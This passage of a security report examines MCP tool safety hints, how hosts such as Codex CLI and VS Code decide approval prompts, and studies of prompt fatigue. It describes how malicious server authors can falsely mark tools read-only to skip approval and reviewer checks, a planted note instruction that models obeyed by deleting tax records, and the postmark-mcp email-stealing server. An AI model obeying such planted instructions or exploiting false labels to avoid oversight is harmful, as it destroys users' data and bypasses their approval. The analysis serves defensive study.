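An attacker would most likely hide an attack in an undeclared side effect, and the code often doesn't show whether such an effect is malicious. For example, code that sends a PDF to a conversion service can look the same as code that steals it, except for the destination address. Other details sometimes help. Shi and colleagues found an "echo" tool, which should only repeat a message, that also adds the server's secret key to its reply. The key goes back to the user's own agent, whereas a thief would have sent it somewhere else, so this is more likely a leftover from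 testing. The key can still leak if the agent passes the reply on.

It would also help to know whether the errors run in both directions, as careless authors' should, or only towards "safe". *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) makes the closest available comparison, using the hints themselves. Waghmare and Sufi rated tools on a five-step scale, from calls with nothing to undo to calls that nobody can undo, and converted each tool's hints to the same scale. The two ratings differed for 118 of 481 tools on 14 servers. The hints were more cautious for 85 of those tools and less cautious for 33.

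The hints differ from the ratings in both directions, as they would if server authors were careless. More of them are too cautious than too lenient, partly because the conversion fills any missing hint with the cautious default. But the ratings are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with help from an AI system, and they say the differences are not verified error rates. One of them reviewed 148 ratings, agreed with 75 and thought 67 should be higher. If he was right, some hints that seemed too cautious were correct, and some that seemed correct were too lenient. Their 14 servers also come from vendors and MCP's own reference set, where malicious authors are unlikely to turn up.

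Most of the mismatches that researchers can see therefore look like carelessness, with some self-interest mixed in. But these studies cover public source code, and an author who plans to deceive people can put the harmful part elsewhere, for example in a remote server whose code nobody else can read, or in an update released after the server has gained users. A low count of suspicious code in public repositories is little evidence of how many authors do this.

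### Which careless errors make a tool look safe

The various kinds of careless error have very different consequences for a host that skips prompts based on hints and applies the defaults when hints are missing.

| Form of error | How it happens | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The author never fills in the hints | False alarm |
| Overclaimed feature | The author describes something not yet built | No effect on hints, or a false alarm |
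| Copied template | The author gives many tools the same labels | False-safe on any tool that does more than the template allows for |
| Side effect not thought of | The author labels the tool's main purpose | False-safe |
| Stale label | The code changes and the label doesn't | False-safe if the tool has gained abilities |

Omission is by far the most common, at around half of all tools, and on such a host it only causes needless prompts. Overclaiming, the most common mismatch in the data of Shi and colleagues, is also mostly harmless here. If an author labels a tool as destructive because a future version will delete files, the user sees an unnecessary warning until then. The exception is a safeguard that is claimed but missing, like the confirmation on the exchange.

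Side effects matter most, because the author isn't lying and may even be right about what the tool is for. Shi and colleagues open with the example of a weather tool that also saves each city the user asks about, updates a user profile and reports the query to an analytics service. Most developers would mark it read-only, which is false under MCP's definition because the tool modifies its environment. Few users would want an approval prompt for it, though some would want to know about the analytics. Many hints that wrongly mark a tool as safe are probably this harmless, but a host that honours them also lets through more harmful tools, such as a "save file" tool in Shi and colleagues' data that also makes the saved file executable.

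Nobody has a good figure for how many hints are false-safe. Waghmare and Sufi's comparison of 481 tools gives a rough indication. If a host asked for approval from the middle of their scale upwards, it would skip the prompt on 20 tools (about 4%) that need one according to their ratings, and ask needlessly about 41. Those servers were well run, and the ratings were drafts. The rate seems similar among tools that can do real damage. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 5% of the destructive tools it sampled are labelled safe and have no confirmation step of their own.

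Stale labels are the hardest to count, because one snapshot of the code can't show whether a wrong description was once right. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), which compared tool descriptions with code, lists stale descriptions among the problems it couldn't capture. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), which covers 37,160 updates to registered servers, notes that the registry keeps no versions of tool definitions, so it has no record of changes in what a tool does. It also seems rare for authors to revise their registry descriptions. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed 19,099 servers for 89 days and found that authors rewrote the descriptions of only 8.6%.

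A tool can change while its hints stay the same. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), researchers sent identical calls to successive releases of the same servers. If a caller asks GitHub's server to create a repository without saying whether it should be private, version 1.3 makes it public and version 1.4 makes it private. The difference matters to someone with confidential code, but the hints would be the same for both versions because the tool adds something either way. The four hints are so coarse that most changes don't make them false, so they go out of date more slowly than a description would, but users can't learn about a change like this one from them.

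A tool's behavior can change even when its author has done nothing. In *ProbeID* (2026), researchers recorded how the tools on 18 servers responded to fixed requests. When they reinstalled the same versions of four of the servers some weeks later, three tools responded differently, two of them on a file-system server, presumably because other packages that the servers rely on had changed. Nothing shows that any hint became false, but a host or registry that checked a server's labels only at installation couldn't assume that they still held after a reinstall, let alone after an update.

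## Approval prompts with and without hints

The value of hints depends on how hosts behave as well as on how often the hints are wrong. Yao and colleagues combined the labels on real tools from 1,000 servers with the behaviour of 41 real hosts. They measured how often a person gets the chance to refuse before an agent deletes data, sends a message or spends money, and then calculated how that would change if hosts relied on hints.

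A person can get this chance in two ways. The host can show an approval prompt, or the server can send the user a question through the host, which MCP calls elicitation. Yao and colleagues describe a server with a tool that deletes a whole database. The server asks the user first, but if the host can't relay the question, the server deletes the database anyway. LibreChat, a chat application, by default neither relays such questions nor shows its own prompts, so someone who connects this server to LibreChat gets no warning.

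### Finding the destructive tools

The official registry listed 29,242 GitHub repositories. Yao and colleagues kept the 17,554 that were public, active and written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. They took the 200 with the most stars, drew 800 more at random, and weighted the results to correct for oversampling the most-starred repositories.

A program found 16,711 tools in the code and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. It looked for names with verbs such as "delete" or "send", descriptions warning that an action is permanent, confirmation steps in the code, and a `destructiveHint` set to true. Yao and colleagues closely examined 366 of the flagged tools. They counted a tool as destructive if some call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

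Two language models from different companies read the code and independently labelled each tool. They agreed on whether a tool was destructive 89% of the time, and a third model labelled the rest. This process classified 269 tools as destructive.

Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They felt sure about 56 and agreed with the models on 51 of those. In the other five, the models had called a tool destructive when the people thought its action was reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Yao and colleagues estimate that correcting this bias would remove the label from about 12% of the tools the models called destructive. The models did better at judging what confirmation a tool required, matching the people on 58 of the 60.

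### How often anyone asks

Most servers leave the asking to somebody else.

| What the server does before a destructive call | Share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and the author sets no destructive hint | 70% |
| Nothing, but the author sets `destructiveHint` to true | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but goes ahead if the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
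| Refuses unless a person answers | 0.5% |

The first two rows together cover the estimated 90% of destructive tools that have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). The split between the two rows is much less certain. A tool in the third row might take an argument called `confirm`, which a model can set to true without asking anyone.

Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that prompt the user by default, but 130 of them would still run if the host couldn't relay the prompt.

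Yao and colleagues chose 41 hosts: 25 open-source applications, such as coding agents and chat programs, and 16 software development kits (SDKs), which programmers use to build their own agents. An AI coding agent traced what each host's code does with an ordinary tool call under default settings. A second agent traced 20 of the hosts and got the same result for each.

By default, 32 of the 41 hosts have no approval step, including all 16 SDKs and 16 of the 25 applications. Seven prompt before ordinary calls, one leaves the decision to a language model, and one, Codex CLI, bases it on the hints.

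Yao and colleagues then paired every destructive tool with every host and checked whether the user would be asked for approval. Across the 25 applications, 60.7% of the pairs run without approval, and across all 41 hosts, 74.9% do. When they added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, which they assessed from documentation, the figure for applications fell from 60.7% to 47.5%.

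These percentages are shares of possible combinations. A host with a million users counts the same as one with a thousand, and users can change the defaults, so 60.7% does not measure the share of real deletions that nobody approves.

### If hosts prompted unless a tool is labelled safe

Yao and colleagues calculate that the unapproved share would fall from 60.7% to 5.4% if every host asked for approval to use a tool unless its author had set `readOnlyHint` to true or `destructiveHint` to false. MCP's defaults imply roughly this rule.

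Most of that fall comes from the approval prompts, not the hints. A host that asked for approval of every call would bring the unapproved share to zero without using the hints at all. The hints only let the host skip some prompts, so the useful comparison has three rows. The last row follows from the definitions.

| Rule for the 25 applications | Destructive tools that run unapproved | Harmless tools in the sample that trigger a question |
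|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 32.5% |
| Ask unless the author labels the tool safe | 5.4% | 82.6% |
| Ask about every tool | 0% | 100% |

The middle rule would ask users about 82.6% of the pairs where the tool is harmless, compared with 32.5% now. Compared with asking about everything, hints remove about 17% of the needless questions and let 5.4% of the destructive tools through without a question. The reduction is small because few careless authors label these harmless tools as safe.

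The saving is probably larger for tools in general. The program had flagged the harmless tools in this sample as possibly destructive, so the sample leaves out most plain lookups like `search_files`, which agents call constantly. But a host using the middle rule would still ask about every unlabelled tool Afsar counted, harmless or not.

Changes on the server's side would either prevent fewer unapproved runs or cause more refusals. If every host relayed servers' questions to the user, 56.7% of the application pairs would still run unapproved, because most servers never send any. If every destructive tool required a person's answer before running, no pair would run unapproved, but 71.0% would end in a refusal because the host couldn't relay the question.

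### Destructive tools with a safe label

The 5.4% that remains under the middle rule consists of destructive tools that their authors marked read-only or non-destructive, on servers that don't ask for confirmation themselves. It's therefore the closest thing to a measured rate of hints that wrongly mark a tool as safe, but it's probably too low.

The flagging program treated `destructiveHint: true` as one reason to flag a tool, so tools with honest warnings were more likely to enter the sample. In 40 repositories that Yao and colleagues checked in full, the program had flagged only 54 of 319 destructive tools. When they added the missed tools, the unapproved share across all hosts rose to 10.6%. That is a minimum because they assumed that tools the program never found had no labels.

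Some of these labels may also be true under MCP's definition. An author could fairly set `destructiveHint` to false on a `send_email` tool, because sending a message adds something without overwriting anything. Yao and colleagues count the tool as destructive because nobody can unsend the email. A host that skipped prompts only for tools with `readOnlyHint` set to true would still show a prompt for it. Yao and colleagues make a similar suggestion for catching tools that wrongly claim to be non-destructive, though it would mean more prompts.

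The 5.4% figure is the share of destructive tools that have a safe label, but a host looking at a safe label needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. As a rough estimate from the raw sample, if 5.4% of the 269 destructive tools and 17.4% of the 97 harmless ones have safe labels, about 15 of those labels are wrong and 17 are right. The sampling weights could change this a good deal, but a safe label on a tool that looks dangerous seems to be wrong much of the time.

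A safe label is surely more reliable on a tool called `search_files` than on one whose name or description suggests deleting, sending or paying. A host could ignore safe labels on such risky-sounding tools. This would catch a careless author who copied the wrong template, but a malicious author could choose a harmless-sounding name.

### What the assumption of an honest server leaves out

Yao and colleagues assume that the server and the host are both honest. They worry that a model might call a destructive tool because it misread the task or because someone planted an instruction in text it read. They tested this with a server they wrote, which held a list of notes. The user asked the agent to delete one old draft, and the list included an instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well.

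Of five low-cost models, one never obeyed the planted instruction, and the other four obeyed it in 479 of 960 runs. In the version of the server that relied on a hint alone, all 180 attempted deletions succeeded because the SDKs that ran the agents ignored the hint.

The 5.4% figure doesn't cover malicious authors, who would choose labels that let their tools run without approval under the rule. How often that happened would depend on how many people install their servers.

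The authors in the sample also had little to gain from labeling their tools, because on 39 of the 41 hosts, setting `destructiveHint` to true did not affect whether the user saw a prompt. If hosts adopted the rule, more authors would have a reason to label their tools, and self-interested ones would label too many as safe. Fewer hints would be missing, but the rate of false-safe hints could rise well above 5.4%.

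How much an attacker gains by skipping the prompt depends on whether the user would have refused.

### What people do with many prompts

Yao and colleagues recorded whether a prompt appears but didn't study whether anyone reads it. Anthropic has published some evidence on that from Claude Code, whose users accepted 93% of its prompts according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

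A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the prompts are probably for harmless commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Perhaps people read plans more carefully, or plans need changing more often.

Many users have also turned off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have used a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. Users seem to do this more as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an Anthropic usage study, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users give the agent more freedom.

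OpenAI has seen similar behaviour with Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes users who switch to an unrestricted mode. Others write rules that are far too broad, and a sizable minority in OpenAI's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run nearly anything.

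*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the request. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script does. These reports can't show how often automatic approval goes well, because people rarely report that.

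People's own reports fit the same pattern. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people, only three reported reading prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts.

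People who get enough needless prompts turn prompting off altogether, and the host then no longer asks even before a deletion. The stronger part of the safety argument for hints is that they might remove enough of these prompts for more users to leave prompting on, even if those users read each prompt no more closely than before. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Salerno and colleagues also found that users already sort requests much as the hints do. Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. So a false read-only label in a prompt could make users less careful. But 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and even a tool correctly labeled read-only can give it that access.

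### Do fewer prompts lead to better decisions?

In the largest experiment on this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with prompts wearing people out. But people who approve quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so they may account for some of the drop. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may well do better. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check.

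If the drop is real, it strengthens the case for hints on honest servers. Late in a long session, a host that asked about everything would catch about 5% of dangerous commands. If hints kept the user as alert as at the start, the host would miss the 5.4% of destructive tools falsely labeled safe, and the user would refuse 17% of the rest, or about 16% overall. The gain from attention would be much larger than the loss from bad labels. But these figures come from very different settings, and today's labels would remove too few prompts to keep anyone that alert.

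Approval rates also affect how much an attacker gains from a false hint. If users approve 86% of clearly dangerous commands, a malicious author who uses a false hint to skip the prompt raises the chance of success from 86% to 100%. The gain is much larger when users are attentive, so a host that makes its users more careful also gives attackers more reason to avoid the prompt.

A second experiment gives less support to the idea that fewer prompts help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were part of the task, and the other seven, such as buying travel insurance or reading the user's private messages, went beyond it.

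| Who decided which actions needed a prompt | Average prompts per person | Share of beyond-task requests approved when shown |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: every action had one | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A language model, which let through eight task actions | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| The participants, who set rules beforehand | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The middle row is close to what perfect hints would do. The model removed eight unnecessary prompts and kept all seven for requests that went beyond the task. Requests worth refusing rose from 39% of the prompts to 70%, yet participants approved slightly more of them (46.1%, up from 40.3%). That difference could easily be chance, but there's no sign of improvement.

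Participants in the last row chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and 114 of their 140 rules were "ask". They then approved two-thirds of the beyond-task requests that reached them, perhaps because they felt that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous ones. Their approval rate was the highest of any group for each of the seven actions, but the comparison is imperfect because their "never" rules had already blocked some requests and Yan assigned the later recruits only to this group.

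Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, while Anthropic's testers did worst after 50. Cutting prompts may therefore help in long coding sessions but do little in short ones. The requests in Yan's study were also milder than a dangerous shell command, and some participants may have wanted the insurance.

The content of the prompt seems to matter at least as much. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient is approved and the tool is permitted, so a short prompt looks fine. Accurate hints on the sending tool wouldn't help, because the problem is how the agent made the file.

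With a short prompt, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests, even though they saw only 12 prompts and had no time to tire. Adding the call's exact arguments lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps lowered it to 32.5%. It was 24.2% when the prompt also included a sentence stating the combined effect of those steps, but this last drop could be due to chance. Approval of harmless requests fell only from 91.7% to 85.8%.

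Better prompts take longer to read, however. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the short prompt and 33.2 seconds with the fullest one. In the tidying job with forty searches and one deletion, asking about every call with the fullest prompt would take the user almost 23 minutes. If the search tool had an accurate read-only label, the host could ask only about the deletion, which would take about half a minute. Few people would put up with the 23 minutes, so fuller prompts are practical only if something removes the needless ones.

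There are also ways to reduce approval prompts without hints. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, cites Anthropic's report that letting commands run freely inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. But a sandbox on the user's computer can't contain what a remote tool server does with a request it receives. Anthropic's automated check, a language model that reviews each call, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the paid testers, but the danger of those commands was visible in their text. When an agent calls a tool on someone else's server, the check receives the call but not the code behind it, so a malicious author can hide a harmful action from it as easily as from the user.

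## Codex CLI and other hosts that let a hint decide

Codex CLI is the terminal version of OpenAI's coding agent. Yao and colleagues traced 41 hosts and classed only Codex CLI as using hints to decide whether to show an approval prompt. A hint, true or false, therefore has more effect in Codex CLI than in almost any other host.

### The rule in Codex

By default, Codex runs a tool without asking if the author has marked it read-only and not destructive, or non-destructive and closed-world. For any other tool it shows an approval prompt. The rule comes to three steps:

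1. If `destructiveHint` is true, Codex asks.
2. Otherwise, if `readOnlyHint` is true, Codex runs the tool.
3. Otherwise, Codex runs the tool only if the author has set both `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` to false.

The first step also appears in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, which says that a tool with a destructive hint always needs approval, even if it has a read-only hint too.

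Codex's approval check at first covered only apps connected through ChatGPT. In February 2026, *Adjust MCP tool approval handling for custom servers* (colby-oai, 2026) extended it to servers that users add themselves. On 20 February, *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls* (colby-oai, 2026) made the destructive hint override the read-only one. Until then, a tool with both labels ran without asking for approval, and one of Codex's automated tests checked that it did. A malicious author has no reason to add a destructive label to a tool already marked read-only, so this fix helps only with careless authors whose labels contradict each other.

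Even after the fix, the rule considered only hints that the author had set. Codex prompted the user if `destructiveHint` was true, or if `readOnlyHint` was false and `openWorldHint` was true. A tool with no hints met neither condition because the rule ignored MCP's cautious defaults, so an unlabelled `delete_file` would have run without a prompt.

OpenAI has since reversed this. By July, *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a blog about Codex, reported that Codex required approval for unlabelled tools. It also describes a new approval setting, `writes`, under which Codex runs tools marked read-only and asks about everything else. OpenAI's *示例配置*, the Chinese edition of its sample Codex settings file, lists `writes` as an alternative to the default, `auto`.

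| Hints the author has set | Rule after 20 February 2026 | Default rule now | `writes` setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| Read-only | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Read-only and destructive | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Non-destructive | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| Non-destructive and closed-world | Runs | Runs | Asks |
| Destructive | Asks | Asks | Asks |

Under the February rule, an author could let a deletion tool run without prompts by leaving the hints blank, while an honest author who warned about deletions triggered a prompt. Under the current rule, an author who wants to avoid the prompt has to write a false hint. A dishonest author can still do that, but a user or reviewer can then point to the false hint as evidence. With a blank hint, nobody can tell whether the author left it out on purpose or forgot it.

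The default rule and `writes` differ only for tools that add things in a closed domain, such as one that adds a note to a local notebook. Misreading "destructive" as "deletes things" could do damage here, because an author may mark a tool that overwrites notes as non-destructive and, correctly, as closed-world. The tool would then run without approval under the default rule, but not under `writes`.

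### Four tools under the rule

The file server from the first section can show what a Codex user experiences with different authors.

| Tool | Hints | What Codex does | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_files`, from an honest author | Read-only | Runs it | The search results |
| `delete_file`, from a careless author who copied the search tool's hints | Read-only | Runs it | A report that the file is gone |
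| `search_files`, from an author who left the hints out | None | Asks | A prompt about a harmless search |
| A harmful tool from a malicious author | Read-only | Runs it | Whatever result the author chose to return |

A careless author can make Codex skip the prompt by wrongly setting `readOnlyHint` to true, as long as `destructiveHint` isn't also set to true. If the author's only mistake is to mark `delete_file` non-destructive, Codex still prompts, because it assumes that a tool with no `openWorldHint` reaches the outside world. The most dangerous careless error in Codex is therefore copying a template that puts a search tool's `readOnlyHint` on every tool.

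For the unlabelled search, Codex shows a prompt that names the server the tool came from. The choices include "Allow" and "Allow for this session", wording that dates from Matin's *add(core): arc_monitor*. According to Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, Codex stores a session approval by server, connector and tool name, then skips the prompt for matching calls. So a user facing forty unlabelled searches can answer one prompt instead of forty. Session approval therefore removes many of the prompts that a read-only hint would, but it relies on the user's judgement rather than the tool author's word.

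Codex doesn't store a call's arguments with a session approval, so a user who allows `delete_file` for the session when asked about one old draft also allows it for every other file.

A missing hint causes more trouble when nobody is at the keyboard. Yao and colleagues ran Codex against a test server with a tool that deletes notes, correctly marked as destructive. In interactive use, Codex showed its approval dialog before any call reached the server, and cancelling the dialog prevented the deletion. Without an interactive user, Codex refused the call because no one could approve it. It would presumably refuse an unlabelled search tool for the same reason, and the job would fail even though the tool is harmless. An author whose users run Codex in automated jobs has a strong reason to add hints, and perhaps to mark tools as safer than they are.

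### Other checks in Codex

Vaughan argues that fraudulent labels can't get a malicious server past Codex if the user has set up its sandbox and reviewer agent properly, but OpenAI's documentation doesn't support this for tool calls.

The sandbox limits what model-written commands can do on the user's machine, but according to OpenAI's sample settings, MCP servers "use separate controls" from the sandbox's network rules. The sandbox also can't contain a remote server.

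The reviewer agent is a language model that can approve or deny requests in the user's place. It checks for data theft and destructive actions, but it evaluates only actions that already need approval. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the main agent continues without review if a tool call stays within the allowed policy. A false read-only label puts the call within that policy, so neither the user nor the reviewer agent checks it.

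Matin's change also gave Codex a way to send tool calls to a separate monitor, which can ask the user a question or block the call. If that monitor sees calls already approved because of their hints, it could use the name to catch a `delete_file` tool falsely marked read-only. A falsely marked tool with a harmless-sounding name would be harder to catch.

Codex's users can also block tools by their hints. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* describes a setting, `destructive_enabled`, that controls whether an app's tools with a destructive hint are available. Turning it off helps prevent the agent's own mistakes, but a dishonest author can avoid the block by labelling a deletion tool read-only, while an honest author's tool is blocked, as Vaughan points out in a list of common labelling mistakes.

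Other settings don't depend on the author. A user can have Codex prompt for every tool on a particular server, or list by name the tools the agent may use. Both take effort, and the user has to suspect the server first.

### VS Code, ChatGPT and Claude Code

VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, has the opposite default, prompting before ordinary tool calls unless the tool is marked read-only. A false read-only label can therefore let a tool make changes without the user's approval, as it can in Codex. Yao and colleagues found that a destructive hint doesn't change how VS Code handles a call. If an author marks a tool both read-only and destructive, VS Code presumably runs it without asking, while Codex would ask.

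VS Code also skips the prompt for servers that run in its sandbox. This exception has a much better basis because the host itself confines the server. The protection therefore doesn't depend on the author's honesty, at least for harm that the sandbox can contain.

ChatGPT's developer mode, which shows unlabelled tools as "WRITE", may also use the hints to decide when to ask for permission. *Custom Internal App (MCP Server) Started Requesting Permission*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, reports that permission requests had begun to appear haphazardly for tools marked read-only, which the developer expected to run without them. If that's right, a false label has less effect in ChatGPT than in Codex, and the effect is less reliable.

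*MCP readOnlyHint in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that since version 0.134.0, released in May, Codex has run tools marked read-only in parallel, as Claude Code does. Previously a single flag covered a whole server, so either all of its tools ran in parallel or none did. Now, if a server author marks three of ten tools as read-only, Codex runs calls to those three at the same time and calls to the other seven one after another.

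| Host | What a read-only hint gets | What a false one would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | No prompt, and parallel calls | A change nobody approved, possibly alongside another that conflicts with it |
| VS Code | No prompt | A change nobody approved |
| ChatGPT developer mode | "READ" in place of "WRITE" | A less wary user, and perhaps fewer permission requests |
| Claude Code | Parallel calls | Two changes that conflict |

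Letting a tool run in parallel is fairly safe on its own, since it gives an attacker little. But Codex uses the same hint to decide whether to skip the prompt, so an author who marks a tool read-only to make it faster also removes its prompt.

### What the rewards do to labels

In September 2025, Nick Taylor turned on ChatGPT's developer mode and found that it listed all the tools on his server as write tools, although they only fetch articles, comments and tags from DEV Community's public interface. *Quick Fix* describes how he added `readOnlyHint: true` and `openWorldHint: true` to every tool, after which ChatGPT showed them as read-only.

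Taylor was an honest author whose only error was leaving out hints he didn't know about. He later told a commenter that no other MCP client had shown him the problem. He fixed it after seeing its effect in one host. The change probably took him a few minutes, and it also made the labels true. Supporters of rewarding hints hope for this effect, and another commenter reported making the same fix for the same reason.

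His second label, `openWorldHint`, defaults to true, so setting it did not change how a cautious host should treat his tools. It seems he was only trying to describe them.

Others adjust hints mainly to get rid of prompts. On the OpenAI forum, the developer whose internal app had started asking for permission had already tried "the other annotations as well" to stop it. Someone suggested setting `destructiveHint` to false on the read-only tools, which is harmless because that hint means nothing on a read-only tool. But both people were choosing labels for their effect on ChatGPT. This habit may partly explain why so many authors in Trofimov and Novikov's census set a destructive hint on tools they had already marked read-only.

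Server authors who use a framework may be unable to set hints themselves. In *MCP plugin*, a request to the developers of the Payload content management system, a user complains that the system generates tools for finding, creating, updating and deleting records but offers no way to set hints on them. The user wants hints because Anthropic's claude.ai uses them to group tools and to decide when a tool requires confirmation. If Payload's developers added sensible defaults, they would fix the hints on many servers at once, but any mistake in the defaults would spread just as widely.

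Glean, a company that sells workplace search, has a plugin with a tool called `run_tool`, which can change data. Before it does, the plugin can ask the user for approval through the host. Codex and Claude also show their own prompts, so the user had to approve the same action twice. In June, the Glean developer swarup-padhi-glean (2026), in *[Plugin] Mark run_tool read-only when HITL gates it*, went further than anyone on the forum and labelled the tool read-only so that the host would drop its prompt.

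The read-only label is false under MCP's definition, and its author knew that the tool could write. But the change is careful, because the user still gets an approval request every time. The plugin sets the hint only when its own approval step is on and the host can relay the question. Otherwise it omits the hint and the host's prompt stays. The developer explains that a read-only claim in that case would let write actions run with no approval at all.

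Codex uses `readOnlyHint` to run calls in parallel as well as to control a prompt, so two write actions labeled read-only could overlap. The discussion of Glean's change doesn't mention this possibility. A company policy that allowed only read-only tools would also allow this tool. And because the label depends on the host's capabilities, a survey based on the plugin's tool list would include a hint that another host might not receive.

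Glean's developer had no honest way to tell the host that the server would ask for approval itself. Yao and colleagues suggest that each host declare whether it obtains a person's approval. A server like Glean's could then skip its own approval request wherever the host already asks, and label its tool truthfully.

An author is unlikely to notice a wrong hint if the host doesn't use it. Vaughan's guide for server authors marks a tool that sends a webhook (an automatic message to another program) as idempotent because sending it twice is safe, and marks one that deletes a user as not idempotent. These labels look backwards under MCP's definition, because a second webhook is a second message, while deleting the same user again usually has no further effect. Codex's approval rule doesn't use `idempotentHint`, so an author who copied the labels would see no difference there. The labels would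 matter in a host that used the hint to decide whether to retry failed calls.

### How a server comes to count as trusted

MCP lets the host decide which servers to trust. Codex's default rule, as Yao and colleagues describe it, treats hints from every server the same way, whether the server is a company's own database server or a stranger's. Installing a server is enough for Codex to trust its hints, as MCP maintainers say it is in most hosts.

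Users can also install tool servers without much thought, because a Codex project can carry its own settings, including a list of servers to load. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI v0.147.0* that version 0.147.0 asks once, on entering an unfamiliar folder, whether the user trusts its contents. If the user declines, Codex ignores the folder's settings and servers. Vaughan presents this as a response to a known vulnerability through which a malicious project could load its own servers without any prompt.

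The question is an improvement, but it is about a folder. Someone who has just downloaded a project to read its code may answer yes with the code in mind, and that answer also lets in the project's servers. Codex can then run any tool on those servers that the author has labelled safe, without asking again.

Plugins raise a similar problem. According to *Model Context Protocol*, a page of OpenAI's Codex documentation, an installed plugin can include tool servers, which Codex starts from the plugin itself. Users can still turn such a server off or have Codex prompt for all its tools. But a user who installs a plugin for another feature may not know that it includes a server, and so may not have judged whether to trust the server's author.

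Owning a server is a much stronger reason to trust it. A company can read its own servers' code if a label looks doubtful, and Codex lets it set an approval mode for each server. It can choose `approve` for its own servers, `auto` for servers whose hints it's willing to believe, and `prompt` for one it has just found online. The developer on OpenAI's forum had no comfortable equivalent in ChatGPT, which kept asking for approval even though the app was internal and its tools had labels. If a company mislabels one of its own tools, though, `approve` removes the prompt that might have revealed the mistake.

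OpenAI curates some of the plugins that Codex can offer to install, and its sample settings include one named `figma@openai-curated`. A directory listing alone is weak assurance, because many servers in the official MCP registry wouldn't even start when Afsar tried them. A reviewer can learn more by calling each tool and comparing the result with its label. This would catch a deletion tool marked read-only, whether its author was careless or lying.

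Such a check works best against careless authors, because a malicious author's server can behave well while it is being watched, as it can with a monitoring proxy. The check works partly against self-interested authors. A directory that rejected servers with missing hints would push authors like Taylor to label their tools, but some would fill in whatever labels got their servers accepted. A reviewer would also have to decide whether to reject a case like Glean's, where the label is false but the user is still prompted.

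A review covers only the version the reviewer tested, and an author can change the server afterwards. This happened with postmark-mcp, an email server that turned malicious once people were already using it.

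## postmark-mcp, an email server that turned malicious

Companies use Postmark to send emails such as receipts and password resets from their own software. In September 2025 someone published an npm package called postmark-mcp, a tool server that let AI agents send mail through a Postmark account. The first versions worked as users expected. The author then added a line of code that secretly copied outgoing mail to an outside address.

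Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and hadn't published its own server on npm before the incident. But it had published source code on GitHub for a server with the same name. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, the attacker took that code, added the line and released the result on npm. The package still named the original programmer, Jabal Torres, as its author. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* identifies Torres as a designer at Postmark whose project is separate from the malicious one. A user who looked up the name would therefore have found a real Postmark employee.

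### The dates and the download figures

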